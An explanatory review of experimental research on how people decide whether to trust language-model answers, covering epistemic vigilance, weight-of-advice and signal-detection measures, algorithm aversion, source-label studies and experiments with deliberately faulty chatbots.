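# How People Calibrate Trust in Language-Model Answers: The Experimental Evidence

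## How people vet human speakers, and how trust in an answer is measured

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast amount of text to reply to questions and requests. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) cite figures showing that most messages to ChatGPT ask for information or practical guidance. Many of the replies are right, but some are hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or have no support. A false reply mostly does harm when somebody believes it, so psychologists and computer scientists have begun to run experiments on which answers people accept and why.

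Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the Suez Canal opened, and it answers "1859" without hedging. The answer is wrong, because digging began that year and the canal opened in 1869.

Several things could make the user doubt the reply. The user may vaguely remember a date nearer 1870, or know that the work took a decade. The reply may include an inconsistent explanation or verbal uncertainty (doubt expressed in words, such as "I'm not sure, but..."). It may link to a page that gives the other date. The chatbot may have got a date wrong the day before. If the user had typed "it was 1859, wasn't it?", the reply may only be repeating that guess. If there is no such warning sign, or the user overlooks it, the user will put 1859 in the essay.

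### Vigilance between people

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental checks people use to decide whether to believe what they are told. People ran these checks on one another long before chatbots existed. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) gave them a common name and an evolutionary rationale in *Epistemic Vigilance*.

Listeners want information that is true and relevant, while speakers want to produce some effect in the listener and do best with whichever message produces it, true or not. If listeners believed everything, speakers could exploit them until listening no longer benefited them, and people would stop listening. Yet people talk constantly and depend on what they hear. Sperber and colleagues conclude that listeners must sort good information from bad well enough to benefit from listening on average. They compare this to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust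 each other not to collide but also monitor each other's paths, mostly without noticing, and watch more closely when somebody starts to swerve.

Some checks, known as source vigilance, concern the speaker's competence, honesty and past record. A listener asks whether the speaker knows the answer and is trying to share it. Ideally, listeners would judge both afresh for each topic and occasion, since a dealer may be reliable about Japanese prints in general but less so about the one in the shop window. That takes effort, so people often rely on general impressions. In one experiment that Sperber and colleagues describe, participants who saw a face for a tenth of a second rated its trustworthiness much as people with unlimited time did, with a correlation of 0.73. This agreement shows that people form the impression quickly, but it isn't evidence that the impression is correct.

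Content vigilance concerns the claim itself, both whether it fits what the listener knows and whether the argument for it is any good. Checking a claim against everything one knows would take too long, but Sperber and colleagues suggest a shortcut. Understanding a sentence requires a listener to recall some related beliefs, and the listener will tend to notice if the claim contradicts them. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. Doctors train for years, so you have to give up either your belief about Gil or your confidence in Lucy, whichever is weaker. Speakers who expect resistance can offer reasons, and the listener then judges those reasons instead of taking the claim on trust.

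A user who vaguely remembers that the canal opened in 1869 but thinks highly of the chatbot may therefore give up the correct date when the chatbot gives a different one. Users with no date in mind have no conflict to notice, and they must be common, because people usually ask about what they do not know.

Sperber and colleagues hold that honesty is a larger problem than competence. They argue that other people, being much like us, are wrong about as often as we are and know things we don't, so even blind reliance on their competence would probably benefit us. But their interests rarely match ours exactly, and sometimes a lie serves them best. This seems plausible for human speakers. The argument about competence does not carry over to a language model, whose mistakes need not resemble those of the person asking. A model can write a correct page on a canal's engineering and get its opening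 date wrong. Competence therefore becomes the main concern with models, though honesty still matters because of flattery and hidden interests.

Researchers disagree about how constantly people run these checks. In experiments from 1990, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people statements about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants had to do a second task while some of the signals appeared. They later tended to remember the false statements from those trials as true, but not the true ones as false, which suggested that people believe a statement first and correct it afterwards. Sperber and colleagues answer that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", participants no longer accepted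 them automatically.

Mazzarella and Vaccargiu (2024), in *Communication*, set out the theories behind this disagreement. Sperber's camp holds that hearing a statement starts two parallel processes, working out what the speaker means and assessing whether to believe it. The philosopher Ruth Millikan compares being told something with seeing it: we believe it directly and assess it only when something disturbs the normal flow. Mazzarella and Vaccargiu argue against direct belief, mainly on evidence that young children already calibrate their trust. Under either theory, the Hopi studies raise a practical concern, because people put little effort into checking what doesn't matter to them, and much of what they ask chatbots is idle curiosity.

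### Honest speakers or watchful listeners

*The Evolution of Testimony* (2013), by the philosopher Michaelian, objects that listeners are too bad at catching liars for Sperber's account to work. Across many laboratory studies, people correctly tell lies from truths about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They look for the wrong signs. In a survey across 75 countries, 64% of people said that liars look away. Of 46 studies that tested this, five found that liars avert their gaze more, six found that truth-tellers do, and 35 found no difference.

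Even the four points above chance may have little to do with the listener's skill. Michaelian adopts a suggestion by the deception researcher Timothy Levine that most people lie seamlessly, while a few lie so badly that almost anyone would notice. This is consistent with the finding that training and experience barely improve detection. Police officers are by and large no better at it than students, though they should be if detection depended on the listener's skill.

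Michaelian argues that testimony is mostly reliable because people mostly tell the truth, and that they do so because lying has drawbacks for the liar. Liars risk their reputation and feel bad about breaking a rule they have absorbed since childhood. They also have to work harder, since they must invent a consistent story, avoid letting the truth slip and watch how the listener reacts. Where lies are rare, it is sensible to believe people by default and scrutinize them closely only when they behave strangely.

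Michaelian also considers the evidence from children weak. In the experiments that Sperber and colleagues cite, young children prefer a puppet with a good record to one with a bad record. But the experimenters had told the children which puppet was unreliable, or had let them watch it make mistakes. The experiments therefore don't show that children can spot an unreliable speaker without a known record, which is a separate ability.

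Sperber's argument is the title of his 2013 reply, *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant*. The 54% figure can't settle the matter, because it comes from lies that people told, and laboratory studies of those lies can't measure how many others went untold for fear of later exposure. Michaelian accepts that people often uncover lies afterwards, through physical evidence or third parties, and that this prospect deters liars, but he reserves the word "vigilance" for detection on the spot. The disagreement is therefore partly about a word. It is also about how much protection listeners have at the moment of listening, and on that question the detection studies support Michaelian. His evidence that lying is rare is weaker. He admits that the direct studies are limited, and infers the rest from the fact that communication has survived poor detection.

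Both sides wrote before chatbots, so their predictions about language models have to be inferred from their premises. If speakers stay honest because exposure would damage their reputation, no similar pressure keeps a language model truthful, and users must rely entirely on their own checks. On Sperber's view, listeners do make these checks, so users should do tolerably well when there are signs of error to detect, such as a conflict with what they know, a bad argument or a record of mistakes.

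Applied to language models, Michaelian's premises imply that users should accept false answers about as readily as true ones. Believing human speakers by default is safe because lying takes effort and puts their standing among friends at risk. A language model has no such standing to lose, and producing a wrong date takes it no more effort than producing the right one, yet people still believe by default. They usually look more closely when a speaker suddenly acts oddly, but smooth text hardly ever gives them that cue. This stretches the argument, since Michaelian wrote about lies and explicitly left open how well people detect incompetence. The companies that sell chatbots also have reputations to protect, though one wrong date does them very little harm.

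### Trust, reliance and the judge-adviser design

Tests of such predictions need to distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is a belief or attitude about how dependable an adviser is, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. Reliance is what a person does with advice: adopting it, adjusting it or rejecting it. The two can diverge. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, points out that people may rate a system highly because it agrees with them, without having assessed its advice. Others distrust a system but have to use it anyway.

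Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) stresses that both are actions and traces the pair to 1997 work on automation by Parasuraman and Riley, who called them misuse and disuse.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that in earlier studies, a person's general propensity to trust did not predict how much that person relied on an AI. In the paper's first experiment, participants instead rate their trust after every problem, and the researchers check whether each rating predicts how readily the participant switches to the AI's answer on the next problem.

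Most of these experiments share a skeleton called the judge-adviser system, which Sniezek and Buckley devised for studying advice between people, as *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* recounts. The participant, or judge, answers a question, receives advice, and answers again. The change between the two answers is the influence of the advice. Early versions mostly asked for numbers. The opening year of the Suez Canal is in fact one of the stock questions that *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* lists. For numbers the usual score is the weight of advice:

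weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A judge who first says 1879, hears 1859 from an adviser and settles on 1874 has moved five of the twenty years toward the adviser's answer, a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it outright.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pools 129 independent samples. In one experiment, described in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Yaniv and Kleinberger paired judges at random with a good or a poor adviser. Judges with the poor adviser gave the advice an average weight of 0.26, about the usual figure in such studies, while judges with the good adviser gave it 0.52. The judges learned how good their adviser was only from ground-truth feedback, meaning that they found out the correct answer after deciding. Between people, then, source vigilance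 can work from a track record, the right and wrong answers the judge has seen. Jones and colleagues note that people also rely more on advisers whose confidence matches their accuracy.

When the adviser is a language model, the advice can take the form of a conversation. Jones and colleagues had participants answer 30 two-option questions on science, logic and probability, rating their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a model, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers told the model which option to argue for, so they controlled exactly how often it argued for the correct answer. Only some participants received feedback on the correct answer after each conversation. The design can also measure an adviser's truth advantage, which is how much more successful it is when arguing for a true claim than for a false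 one. The questions were deliberately hard. Ninety students who tried them beforehand got 47% right, no better than guessing, so many participants probably had little knowledge to check the model's arguments against.

When answers are simply right or wrong, the design has eight possible outcomes, because the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong. Combining these outcomes can mislead. For example, if a participant wrongly believes the canal opened in 1859, hears the same date from the model and keeps it, a simple count records overreliance, though the advice may have changed nothing. Schemmer and colleagues therefore look only at cases where the participant's first answer and the advice disagree and one of them is right. They measure how often participants who began wrong switch to correct advice (relative AI reliance) and how often those who began right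 keep their answer despite wrong advice (relative self-reliance). Raees and Papangelis found this approach in ten of the 22 experiments.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, did something similar with ten datasets containing over 41,000 human judgements, on matters such as skin lesions, deepfake videos and news headlines. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, people adopted it 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. This looks more like stubbornness than skill, since people mostly kept their own answer in both cases. However, the advice was only a choice or a probability, not a conversation in which the AI could argue for its answer.

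Answering before seeing advice may itself encourage people to stick with their first answer. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 use this answer-first order, because researchers need a first answer to tell whether the advice changed someone's mind or the person already agreed with it. Hardly anyone writes down a guess before asking a chatbot, so most users have no commitment to defend when the reply arrives. Answer-first experiments may well understate overreliance in daily use. Showing the question and advice together, as four of the 22 experiments did, is closer to daily use, but researchers then can't tell whose mind changed.

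### One hundred answers

Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, whatever the average level of trust. It is the purpose of vigilance, and it is easy to miss with the wrong measure. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. User A accepts every answer. User B accepts 60 of the 70 right answers and 12 of the 30 wrong ones. User C has heard that the model is right 70% of the time and accepts a random 70% of its answers.

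Signal detection theory, a set of tools for separating sensitivity from bias, starts from two rates:

hit rate = right answers accepted / all right answers

false-alarm rate = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

The false-alarm rate is the rate of overreliance, and 1 minus the hit rate is the rate of underreliance. User B has a hit rate of 60/70, or 0.86, and a false-alarm rate of 12/30, or 0.40. For User C both are 0.70. A single number, d-prime, combines them:

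d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The formula is based on a model in which each answer seems more or less sound to the user, who accepts those above some cut-off. Apparent soundness follows one bell curve for right answers and another of the same width for wrong answers. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes d′ as the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations. This distance is 1.07 − (−0.25), or about 1.3, for User B and 0 for User C.

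| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 70 | 70 | 60 | 49 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 30 | 30 | 12 | 21 |
| Share of all answers accepted | 100% | 72% | 70% |
| Hit rate | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| False-alarm rate | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| d′ | undefined | 1.3 | 0 |
| Final score if each question has two options | 70 | 78 | 58 |

The formula can't be used directly for User A, who accepted every answer, because z(1) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to each count of acceptances and 1 to each total. This gives User A a d′ of about 0.3, even though accepting everything shows no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The value is above zero only because there were 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. Small positive values are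 therefore suspect when participants accept nearly everything.

The last row of the table assumes that rejecting one option means choosing the other. User B gains 18 correct answers by rejecting wrong ones, loses 10 by rejecting right ones, and finishes with 78 correct. User C, whose average trust matches the model's accuracy exactly, finishes with 58, fewer than User A, who never considered whether to trust an answer. Accepting answers at a rate that matches the model's accuracy doesn't help unless the user has some idea of which ones to reject.

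The cut-off matters as well as the skill. Signal detection theory measures it with the response bias, c:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Negative values of c mean a lean towards accepting, and User B's is −0.4. Berger and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the advice accepted it 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of 0.6, so people discriminated weakly and leaned towards rejection. They also show that the best cut-off depends on whether the user or the model is more accurate. If the model improved to 95 right answers out of 100 and User B's hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, User B would finish with about 84 correct and User A with 95. As models improve, users who become neither more discriminating nor more accepting will rely on them too little.

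Accepting and rejecting are crude responses, and many researchers ask for a probability instead: how likely is this answer to be right? Calibration is the agreement between how often a person expects answers to be right and how often they are. To score it, researchers sort the answers into groups by the probability the user gave and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − pₖ|

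In group k there are nₖ of the N answers, aₖ is the share that were right, and pₖ is the average probability the user gave. An error of 0 is perfect. If User C gives every answer a 70% chance of being right, there is one group, its accuracy is 70%, and the error is 0. If User B gives 95% to the 72 answers they accepted and 50% to the 28 they rejected, the shares that were right are 83% and 36%, and the error is 0.12. User B scores worse than User C, even though User B can tell good answers from bad and User C is guessing.

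AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, corrects for that. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off, and the area under it has a simple reading:

AUC = P(a random right answer gets a higher probability than a random wrong one) + ½ × P(a tie)

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect sorting. Users A and C both score 0.5 because all their comparisons are ties, and User B scores 0.73. Under the bell-curve assumption, d′ = √2 × z(AUC), so a d′ of 1.3 should correspond to an AUC of about 0.82. User B's AUC is lower because two levels of confidence produce many ties.

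Each way of asking people about their trust therefore misses something different. A rating at the end of a session reduces a hundred decisions to one impression. User C could correctly report that the model is right about 70% of the time and still not know whether to believe its answer about the canal. Ratings also don't record what people did.

Acceptance rates record behaviour, but they barely distinguish User B (72%) from User C (70%). If a warning label cut acceptance from 72% to 60%, people might be rejecting more wrong answers, more right ones, or both. To find out which, researchers need separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice. Yet of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance and only eight measured underreliance, even though they had chosen experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance.

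Probability estimates give the most detailed measure of trust, but they don't show what people will do with an answer. Someone who thinks an answer is 55% likely to be right may copy it into an essay or spend ten minutes checking it. The scores computed from these estimates can also mislead. Calibration error can be zero for a user who can't tell right answers from wrong ones. AUC ignores the overall level of belief, so a user who put 99% on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one would have a perfect AUC despite believing nearly everything.

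## Starting trust in AI and human advisers

Someone who asks a chatbot a question for the first time has never seen it get anything right or wrong, so they have to start from a general idea of what machines are good at. Psychologists studied that idea before chatbots arrived, using simple statistical formulas as the advisers, and gave their findings two opposite names, "algorithm aversion" and "algorithm appreciation."

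### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave the name "algorithm aversion" to people's tendency to pick a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. In their first study, 361 people played business school admissions officers and had to predict how well real past applicants had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Some participants first saw how 15 of the model's predictions turned out, some made 15 predictions themselves, some did both and some did neither. Each participant then chose whether the model's next ten predictions or their own would determine a cash bonus.

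Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen it outperform them. This was a poor choice, because people's errors were at least 15% larger than the model's in all five studies.

In this work, participants who had seen no results trusted the model more than themselves. In one study, their confidence on a five-point scale averaged 3.04 in the model and 2.70 in their own forecasts. Among participants who had seen only the model's results, confidence in it averaged 2.49. In another study, where the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, participants who had seen no results again had slightly more confidence in the model, at 3.30 against 3.11. Many later papers cite this work as proof that people distrust algorithms in general, but the aversion appeared after people saw the model make mistakes.

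Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out this misreading and measured starting trust more directly. Their participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. It was the average of 415 earlier guesses, so Logg and colleagues could truthfully attribute it to other people or to an algorithm, since taking an average is a very simple algorithm. The weight of advice was 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human one. The figures were 0.37 and 0.21 for predictions of song rankings, and 0.38 and 0.26 for guesses about who would find whom attractive. Logg and colleagues had also asked 119 researchers to forecast the attraction result, and on average they expected participants to give more weight to the advice labelled as human.

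The human advisers in these experiments were other participants, with no special knowledge of songs or body weight. People who prefer an algorithm to a random stranger may still prefer a doctor to an algorithm. The preference for the algorithm also weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

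Recent reviews suggest that whether people prefer AI or a human depends on the task. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) describes a meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. People preferred AI when they thought it more capable than a human at the task and the task did not call for personal treatment. If either condition failed, they preferred the human. According to MIT Sloan, predicting a product's sales and dating a painting meet both conditions, but patients often want a human doctor to look at a skin lesion, even when the software is more accurate, because they feel that their case is unique. If this account is right, people should be happy to ask AI for a fact such as the opening date of the Suez Canal. However, coders rated each task on these two conditions after the fact, so the pattern is a correlation across studies that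 also differed in other ways.

The date of a study matters too. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from two decades of consumer experiments and found a small average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. The aversion was close to zero in the most recent years and smaller in more realistic studies. Many people evidently have no firm starting view. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people split about evenly when asked to choose between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings, and that a significant number moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it.

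### A language model against human advisers

Jones and colleagues compared a language model with human advisers who, unlike these older advisers, could argue back. In all four of their experiments, participants answered questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser who had been told to argue for a particular side. The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. The adviser supported the participant's answer in two of them and opposed it in the other two. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed.

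In Experiment 4, the adviser was either GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, or another participant given the same instructions. A "helpful" adviser argued for the correct answer in all four early conversations, and a "mixed" adviser did so in two of them. Participants learned the correct answer after every conversation. The researchers picked questions on which participants felt confident. Average confidence was around 90%, but half of those confident answers were wrong. The researchers told participants that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically. A final conversation was completed by 263 people, 140 with GPT-5 and 123 with a person.

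| | GPT-5 | Human advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Participant ended on the adviser's side, all conversations | 83% | 65% |
| The same, first conversation, when they disagreed | 83% | 50% |
| The same, final conversation, helpful adviser | 90% | 51% |
| The same, final conversation, mixed adviser | 55% | 45% |
| Typical message length, in characters | 237 | 56 |
| Conversations in which the adviser used mathematics | 59% | 13% |

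The top row includes conversations in which the participant already agreed with the adviser and only had to keep their answer. The second row is a better measure of starting trust because everyone in it had to change their mind to follow an adviser with no track record. Five in six people did so with GPT-5, and half did with the human advisers.

A good record then made GPT-5 much more persuasive but barely helped the human advisers. After four correct conversations, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of participants in the last one, compared with 55% when it had been right only half the time. For human advisers the difference was six percentage points, which could easily be chance. Participants noticed which human advisers had been wrong more often, but did not rate the accurate ones as more reliable.

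Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in a language model starts high and is then lost, rather than being built up. Their data support the first part of this conclusion better than the second. The 83% starting figure is inflated because four-fifths of the first arguments in Experiment 4 were for correct answers, compared with about half of the final ones. In the mixed group, where the first argument was as likely to be wrong as right, GPT-5's success rate began at 74%. It then fell to 55% in that group and reached 90% in the helpful group. Trust therefore seems to have moved in both directions, though the rise is an exploratory result and is only borderline significant in another version of the analysis.

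### Trust in the source or skill in arguing

The interface called both kinds of adviser "an advisor", and nobody told participants which kind they had. The gap between 83% and 50% therefore may not mean that people trust AI more than they trust each other. However, 94% of those advised by GPT-5 said afterwards that it had been an AI, and recognising this could have made them more willing to agree.

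The human advisers provide a rough test of whether people trust an adviser more when they think it is an AI, because 53% of the people who talked to one believed it was an AI. The advisers persuaded 51% of these participants and 47% of those who thought they were talking to a person, which is no real difference. The test is weak, since with around 60 people in each group it could have missed a gap of 15 points, and participants only reported their guess at the end. Still, it gives no sign that this belief had the very large effect needed to explain the results.

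The advisers' messages differed much more. The two kinds of conversation had about the same number of messages, but GPT-5's were four times as long and far more likely to contain a calculation or a general principle. The human advisers were ordinary participants who had to defend a side the researchers had picked, which on 48% of trials was the opposite of their own answer. Even when they had the correct answer to defend, 35% of their conversations contained a false statement, such as the claim that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. GPT-5 made false statements in about 5% of such conversations. This may be why a good record did so little to raise trust in the human advisers, since a correct answer defended with absurd reasons gives a listener little cause to trust the adviser more.

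Another experiment by the same team supports the same conclusion. A one-line hint under the name "The LLM Assistant" persuaded 17% of participants in the final round, while a full conversation persuaded 42%. People mostly ignored an answer they knew a language model had recommended until the model argued for it.

I would not call the participants gullible for starting at 83%, to borrow the usual complaint.

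GPT-5 would normally argue for the answer it had worked out to be correct, and participants had been right on only half of these questions, so it was sensible for them to defer to it at first. This failed only because the researchers had instructed the model to argue for wrong answers too.

### The same text under different labels

Experiments that keep the text fixed and change only the name attached to it can isolate trust in the source. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) crossed the two factors, so that some participants read a language model's text under a human label and others read human text under an AI label. Average trust scores were:

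| | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Text by a language model | 3.92 | 3.78 |
| Text by a human | 3.67 | 3.56 |

An AI label lowered trust by about 0.13 points, whoever had written the text. With the same label, readers trusted the model's text about 0.23 points more than the human's, so they still trusted it more when both texts were labelled honestly. This fits the interpretation of Experiment 4 that the model's advantage comes from what it writes, and that the AI label, if anything, reduces that advantage.

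Ethical advice shows a similar split. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, took dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column, and had the older model GPT-4 answer them in the style of the columnist, a philosophy professor. People who saw only the dilemma chose advice from a human expert over advice from an AI 72.6% of the time. Other participants read both answers and chose the human's 53.2% of the time when the answers were correctly labelled, and 46.3% of the time when the labels were hidden. Reading the advice lowered the preference for the human by about 19 points, and hiding the labels lowered it by about seven more. Some of the 19-point drop may reflect a change in the question, because the first group said whose advice they would like to receive and the others said which answer was more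 useful.

In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), 285 participants rated advice written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified planner or an online forum, with the same facts, figures and recommendation in each version. Without source labels, participants rated the planner's style above the AI's on eight of ten measures, and correct labels changed little. A false label on the AI-style advice raised its ratings for overall quality by 0.42 standard deviations. Since participants preferred the human expert's style when the substance was the same, the model's lead in the health experiment may come more from the content of its answers than from their style.

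In two other experiments, the label had little effect on how people responded to advice. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* attributed advice to a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. The label accounted for about 3% of the variation in how credible people found the advice and 1% of the variation in whether they thought someone should take it. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with a language model that argued against it. The researchers told some of them that the model was an AI and others that it was a human expert. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that belief fell whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert.

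*Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports the largest label effect. Participants judged comments, some of which contained faulty reasoning. Among those who remembered their label correctly, average trust was 3.69 for comments labelled as human and 2.88 for comments labelled as AI. Comments with no label scored 2.71, which suggests that the gap arose because the human label raised trust, not because the AI label lowered it. This matters for chatbots because their users know they are reading a machine's answer and seldom have a human version to compare it with.

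Studies that let readers guess the author are harder to interpret. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell AI advice from expert advice, and they preferred the advice that AI had actually written. Yet 93.55% of them preferred the advice they believed an expert had written. They may have been biased in favour of experts, or they may have assumed that advice they liked came from an expert. Separating these explanations requires assigning the author labels at random.

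Across these experiments, the type of human adviser the AI is compared with partly explains the conflicting results. People tend to trust algorithms and language models more than anonymous fellow participants, as in the work of Logg and colleagues, but this preference shrinks or disappears when the human is a columnist or a certified planner. *Label Over Logic?* does not fit this pattern neatly, since its plain human label was enough to raise trust.

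### Distrust of other people

Another possibility is that people turn to AI because they distrust the humans available to them. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, call this deferred trust. They gave 55 Colombian undergraduates 30 imaginary situations, ranging from wanting to know when the light bulb was invented to wanting revenge. For each one, the students chose an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest as a guide. They chose adults 35% of the time and chatbots 28%, preferring chatbots for factual matters and people for social and moral ones. Students who had reported less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose the chatbot.

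The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. If dishonesty is the main worry about human speakers, as Sperber and colleagues argue, a machine with no obvious stake could appeal to someone who suspects people of having one. However, three of the study's five options were human, so a student who trusted none of them had only the chatbot and the voice assistant left, and would pick the chatbot more often without trusting it more than other students did. The study is also correlational, and its participants received no advice. A proper test would lower trust in a human adviser among randomly chosen participants and then measure how far they followed an AI's advice.

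### Wary answers and ready acceptance

People tend to sound cautious about AI when asked about it in the abstract. Before the task, the same Colombian students gave AI an average trust rating of 3.2, compared with 3.7 for adults and 3.6 for peers. In the advice-column experiment, when participants had no advice to read, they chose a human nearly three-quarters of the time. But people can be much less cautious in practice. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, 410 people answered general-knowledge questions and then saw advice that supposedly came from a language model. They switched their answers 58% of the time when the advice contradicted them.

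The advice came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time, about as often as the people receiving it. Switching did not change their accuracy, which stayed at 63%. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, by contrast, people who disagreed with an AI adopted its answer only 34% of the time even when it was right. People may defer more on general knowledge than on photographs or headlines, which they feel able to judge for themselves. No group in the general-knowledge experiment was told that the same advice came from a person, so its 58% switching rate is not evidence that the AI label made people more willing to switch.

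In the meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues, AI did better in studies that measured attitudes than in studies that measured behaviour, so people do not always express more wariness of AI than they show in their behaviour. Ratings also become much more favourable after people have had a conversation. Participants in Experiment 4 rated GPT-5 as more reliable and more likeable than the human advisers. In the general-knowledge experiment, participants who reported more trust in the model followed it more often, with a correlation of 0.58.

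High trust ratings do not always change what people do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a real lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody, and the researchers truthfully told them which. Participants rated ChatGPT as far more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations. ChatGPT also wrote more, at 525 words per conversation compared with 65 for the human advisers. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

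One reason is that the advice barely differed. When advisers named a sum, both kinds suggested about £36 on average, so a participant who trusted ChatGPT completely had no reason to give more or less than one who trusted a stranger. Maier and colleagues therefore show that people can trust one adviser much more than another without behaving differently, but we can't tell from their experiment whom people would have followed if the two advisers had disagreed.

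## Noticing a false answer from its content

High starting trust in a chatbot does little harm if people catch its false answers as they read them. The quickest way to do this is to compare each answer with what they already believe. This plausibility check is part of content vigilance, takes almost no time and needs no second source.

Plausibility checking works least well for the people who most need help. If a model's answer wrongly gives 1859 as the year the Suez Canal opened, the check does nothing for a user who has no date in mind, and it reassures one who already believes that date.

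*Can learners navigate imperfect generative pedagogical chatbots?* looked at how people studying science and technology online handled a chatbot's factual errors. Tiffany Li, who led the research, told Stevens News that learners who saw no conflict between the chatbot and their own knowledge felt no need to check. Those new to the topic sometimes assumed the chatbot knew better. Learners who trusted it less reported its errors correctly more often.

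Surveys can't measure how often people miss false answers, because people can't report errors they didn't notice. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had experienced hallucinations, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. Of those who had, more than half said they recognized the error by the poor quality of the content. Most readers would not notice a false date in a well-written paragraph, so measuring missed errors requires experiments in which the researchers know which answers are false.

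### Puzzles with a faulty assistant

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three such experiments with 1,372 participants in total. All three were preregistered: the researchers recorded their predictions and planned analyses in advance. Participants solved seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind at once. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

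Participants with AI access could consult a chatbot next to each puzzle as much as they liked, or not at all. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short rationale.

In Study 1, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71% when it was set to give correct answers and 31% when it was set to give faulty ones. They opened the chat on only about half of the puzzles, but when they did, they accepted 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its faulty ones. In signal detection terms, this is a d′ of about 0.6 with a strong bias towards accepting.

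The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's harm, because its wrong answers were the tempting ones and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Overall accuracy is a better measure. It was 14 points lower with a faulty chatbot than with none, and people opened the chat on 53% of the faulty puzzles. If the chatbot affected only those who opened it, their accuracy fell by about 27 points. So for every 80 faulty answers that people accepted, they would have solved about 27 of the puzzles on their own and got the other 53 wrong anyway.

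Those 27 could have found the right answer, but seeing the wrong one did not prompt them to try. This kind of failure is likely on these puzzles because a wrong answer that matches the reader's first intuition easily seems plausible, and the reader has to do the arithmetic to see the problem.

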